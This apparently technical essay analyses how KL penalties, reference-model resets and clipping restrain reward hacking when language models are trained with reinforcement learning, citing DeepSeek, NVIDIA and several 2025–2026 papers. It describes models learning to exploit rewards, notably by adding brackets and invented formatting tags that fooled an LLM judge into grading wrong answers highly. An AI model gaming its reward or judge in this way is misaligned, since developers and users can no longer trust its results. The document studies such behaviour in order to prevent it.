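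Stability is a good reason to keep a penalty, but coefficients this small offer almost no protection against cheating. Suppose that passing a check earns a reward of 1 and that the reference model would find a certain way to fool the check once in a trillion attempts. A policy that uses that trick nearly every time has a KL divergence of 27.6 nats from the reference model. The penalty is 0.028 at DeepSeek's coefficient and 0.003 at NVIDIA's, so a policy that couldn't otherwise pass would get a higher net reward by cheating. For comparison, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported the best human ratings at coefficients of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor ones at 0 and at 2. Its reward came from a learned model with a different scale, so the coefficients aren't strictly comparable.

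NVIDIA's run shows that such a penalty does little to restrain a model. In its third stage, the model's responses suddenly became much longer because it repeated its answers and failed to stop. The team fixed this by changing the reward to penalize responses that didn't end properly.

### The penalty that training code often applies

The formula in several of these recipes has a further weakness. For each sampled output, let w be the reference model's probability divided by the trained policy's. *DeepSeek-R1*, *Scaling Up RL* and *DeepTool* all write the penalty as

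w − log w − 1.

The average of this expression over the policy's own outputs equals D, so it measures the divergence correctly. But training follows the penalty's gradient, which is wrong if the code differentiates the expression while treating the sampled outputs as fixed. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with a β of 0.1. Versions with a correct gradient always scored higher across the evaluation tasks than the version with the biased gradient.

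In the biased gradient, each output contributes (1 − w) times the gradient of its log-probability. Averaging over the policy's outputs gives the gradient of the opposite KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's outputs instead. That divergence strongly penalizes a policy for dropping old behavior, but its penalty for new behavior barely depends on how rare that behavior was under the reference model.

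In the earlier example, an event earns a reward of 1 and has a one-in-a-trillion chance under the reference model. With a β of 0.1, the true KL penalty holds its probability to 2.2 in 100 million. With the reversed gradient, once training comes across the event, its probability rises to about 90%, whether it started at one in a trillion or one in a million. A bounded reward then no longer gives the protection it gave under exact tilting. A developer can restore that protection by subtracting the log ratio from the reward, as older RLHF code did.

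### What a reset does to the anchor

DeepSeek's developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. NVIDIA's team did so when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and also restarted the optimizer. They had noticed that late in training the KL term came to dominate the objective and updates shrank. Scores started rising again after the first reset. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also refreshes its reference on a schedule, and compares the penalty to a trust region, which limits how far a policy moves in one stretch of training.

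The exact optimum shows what happens to the original anchor. The first round ends at a policy proportional to π0 exp(U/β). If that policy becomes the new reference, the second round multiplies by exp(U/β) again, and after k rounds the result is proportional to

π0 exp(kU/β).

Suppose the reward is fixed, each round of training reaches its optimum, and the reference model is then reset to the resulting policy. After k rounds with coefficient β, the result is the tilted policy for a single round with coefficient β/k. For example, ten rounds at 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at 0.01.

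The table shows what happens to a hypothetical outcome over four rounds. The original model produces this outcome one time in a million, and it earns 5β more reward than every other outcome.

| Rounds completed | Chance of the outcome | Divergence from the latest reference | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.0006 nats | 0.0006 nats |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.09 nats | 0.19 nats |
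| 3 | 77% | 2.4 nats | 10 nats |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.25 nats | 13.8 nats |

A developer who watches only the divergence from the current reference would see it fall in the last round, even though the policy was 13.8 nats from the original model, which imitated people. By then the reference has also learned the exploit. The assumption that the reference model rarely misbehaves applied to the original model, and training on the proxy gives no reason to extend it to later references.

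R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 periods of 400 steps. If each period had reached its optimum, the effective coefficient at the end would have been about 0.00004. Real periods probably stop short of the optimum, but the effective coefficient still falls with each reset. A penalty with regular resets therefore controls how quickly a policy moves but sets no fixed limit on how far it can go.

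### Why resets can still beat a weak fixed penalty

Resetting the reference model can work better than simply starting with a smaller β. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large reward model supplying the gold reward. They compared a fixed penalty of 0.06 with a penalty of 0.3 whose reference they reset every 200 steps. After 1,200 steps, the two should have had nearly the same optimum, since 0.3 divided by six rounds is 0.05. Their proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets.

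They also compared final models after tuning β separately for each method. These are win rates against reference summaries, with the gold model as the judge:

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
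| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Their explanation concerns sharp peaks in the reward. If true quality changes smoothly but a reward model gives two nearly identical replies very different scores, at least one score must be wrong, so a policy on a sharp peak is probably exploiting an error. The gradient of the reward tends to be smaller where the reward is flat. In their runs, the gradient jumped after each reset, and as it then shrank, the reward model's predictions for the current policy became more accurate. The next round therefore began in a region where the reward model was more reliable. Lowering β to β/i in round i without moving the reference helped, but less than resets did. They think resets work better because a moving reference keeps the policy near the good region it has just found.

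The proof behind this account is for policies that choose from a continuous range of actions with normally distributed noise, which language models don't do. Another possible explanation is that their code put the penalty in the loss, so training may have followed the reversed gradient. In that case, k rounds at β are no longer equivalent to one round at β/k. In the one-in-a-trillion example, two rounds at β = 0.1 lead to 99%, and one round at β = 0.05 leads to 95%. The similar proxy rewards are some evidence against this explanation, but nobody has ruled it out.

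Resets also did not always beat a fixed penalty. In the researchers' test on general instructions, they did better by half a point at 0.5 billion parameters, but worse by half a point at 1.5 billion and by 3.6 points at 3 billion. A method that penalized the size of the gradient directly, with no KL term, did best at all three sizes. That result supports the explanation better than the reset results do.

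### What else limits movement

PPO and GRPO usually include clipping. Training may make several updates from one batch of replies, and once a rewarded token's probability exceeds 1 + ε times its value when the batch was generated, clipping stops that token from contributing to the update. *DAPO* points out that at the common setting of ε = 0.2, a token with a 1% chance can rise only to about 1.2% per batch. *DAPO* raised ε for the upper limit to 0.28 because the usual setting was holding back rare but useful tokens.

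Clipping limits how much a token's probability can grow per batch, but the growth compounds. At the full rate on every batch, a token could go from a probability of one in a million to 1% in 51 batches when ε is 0.2, in 38 when it is 0.28, and in 4 at DeepSeek's setting of 10. Reasoning runs often last for a thousand steps or more. Sometimes clipping has no effect. Hu and colleagues made exactly one policy update per batch, so the policy had not yet changed when their code computed the ratio, and the ratio was always 1. Their recipe kept updates small by using a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

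Training only on the model's own samples is a stronger restraint, at least on sudden changes. Hu and colleagues collected 8,192 replies per step for about 1,200 steps, or nearly ten million in total. If the model's output probabilities stayed fixed, a trick with a one-in-a-trillion chance per reply would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing even once. But training changes these probabilities, so it can still reach such a trick gradually.

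With pass-or-fail rewards, a policy gains nothing by optimizing an answer further once it passes. In GRPO, a prompt produces no update when all its sampled answers pass, even if they all pass by cheating, so training on that prompt can't correct the cheating. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a policy that passes while staying close to it scores no higher than one that repeats a single strange answer that also passes.

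There are few measurements of how far these methods move a model. *DAPO* justifies removing the penalty by saying that the model can diverge significantly, but gives no figure in nats. Published accuracies imply a minimum. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, which requires an average divergence of at least 0.96 nats per answer. The real figure is almost certainly much larger, because the model also learned to write far longer answers. If the divergence were 0.01 nats per token, a 10,000-token answer would total 100 nats.

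### Tests against learned cheating

Ackermann and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained two small models on grade-school math problems and compared rewards from a rule that checked the final answer with rewards from a judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer and graded each reply from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the trained models learned to add many brackets and made-up formatting tags, which led the judge to give wrong answers high grades. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

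| Training | 0.5 billion, rule | 0.5 billion, judge | 1.5 billion, rule | 1.5 billion, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

For the larger model, the KL penalty turned a collapse into a useful improvement. It raised the smaller model's score by 3.5 points, which is within the variation between runs. With the reliable rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and the larger one's hardly at all. These results probably understate what a KL penalty can do, since the researchers used a β of 0.05 from their earlier experiments without tuning it. The larger model's figures also come from single runs, so the size of its gain from the penalty is uncertain.

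*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case where the penalty did harm. The paper studies answers that pass a check by cheating and how training on one prompt changes behavior on others. Depending on the task's settings, ordinary GRPO training lowered the share of cheating by 0.10 or raised it by 0.66. In a setting where training lowered it, increasing β to 0.3 erased the benefit and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. As the tilting formula predicts, a strong penalty preserves the original model's mix of honest and dishonest passing answers, which helps only if training would have made the mix worse. The same reasoning suggests that a penalty would have helped in the settings where cheating grew.

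*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) offers similar evidence, though it isn't about cheating. Its method trains a model without any outside check on its answers. Changing the KL penalty made little difference on mathematics, which the model was trained on, but accuracy on coding tasks was highly sensitive to it. Staying close to the original model seems to help most when the reward carries little information about what developers want.

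### Limiting damage or repairing the proxy

Critics object that a penalty doesn't correct a faulty reward, whatever the value of β. Tang, Chen and He (2026) show this in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* by subtracting a policy's penalized score under the true reward from its penalized score under the proxy reward. The penalty is the same in both scores, so it cancels, leaving the average reward error under the policy.

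An optimist can reply that nobody asked it to. The penalty's purpose is to limit damage, and the next step in the same paper shows how distance matters. The average error is at most

√(1 + χ²) × (root-mean-square error on the reward model's training data),

where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from those data. If the root-mean-square error is 0.05, the average error is at most 0.1 when χ² is 3, and at most 0.5 when χ² is 99. Staying close limits the multiplier. I​n this form the reply is sound, but it is an argument for a chi-squared limit around the data, and a small KL divergence can go with an enormous χ². It also gives no support to resets, which let the anchor drift away from the data.

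The judge experiment allows a rough comparison between adding a KL penalty and repairing the reward signal. With the unreliable judge, adding the penalty raised the larger model's accuracy by 54 points. Replacing the judge with a reliable rule, while keeping the penalty, raised it by another 17. With the rule in place, the penalty made no useful difference. So repairing the reward signal is the better option, and the penalty is most useful when developers can't do that.

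DeepSeek's developers seem to have reached a similar view. They avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because these had proved easy to exploit in large-scale training. They had no rule for scoring general helpfulness, so they used preference-based rewards for it, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that training on these rewards for longer could lead to reward hacking.

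Methods that repair the reward still tend to depend on how far the policy moves from the reference model or the preference data. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trains without a KL penalty and reaches a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, but it uses the measured KL divergence to set how much to distrust the reward. The pessimistic reward model of Xu and colleagues also needs no KL penalty, but its guarantee covers only policies whose behavior is well represented in the preference data.

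*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches for models that generate images. It compares the reward being optimized with two other reward models and flags images as doubtful when that reward ranks them much higher than the others do. In the paper's experiments, penalizing only the most doubtful 10% or so of samples was enough to prevent reward hacking. This targets the samples where the reward is least reliable, provided the other reward models don't share the same mistake. *GARDO* also resets the reference model during training, so even the doubtful samples are eventually held close to a model that has itself been trained on the proxy.
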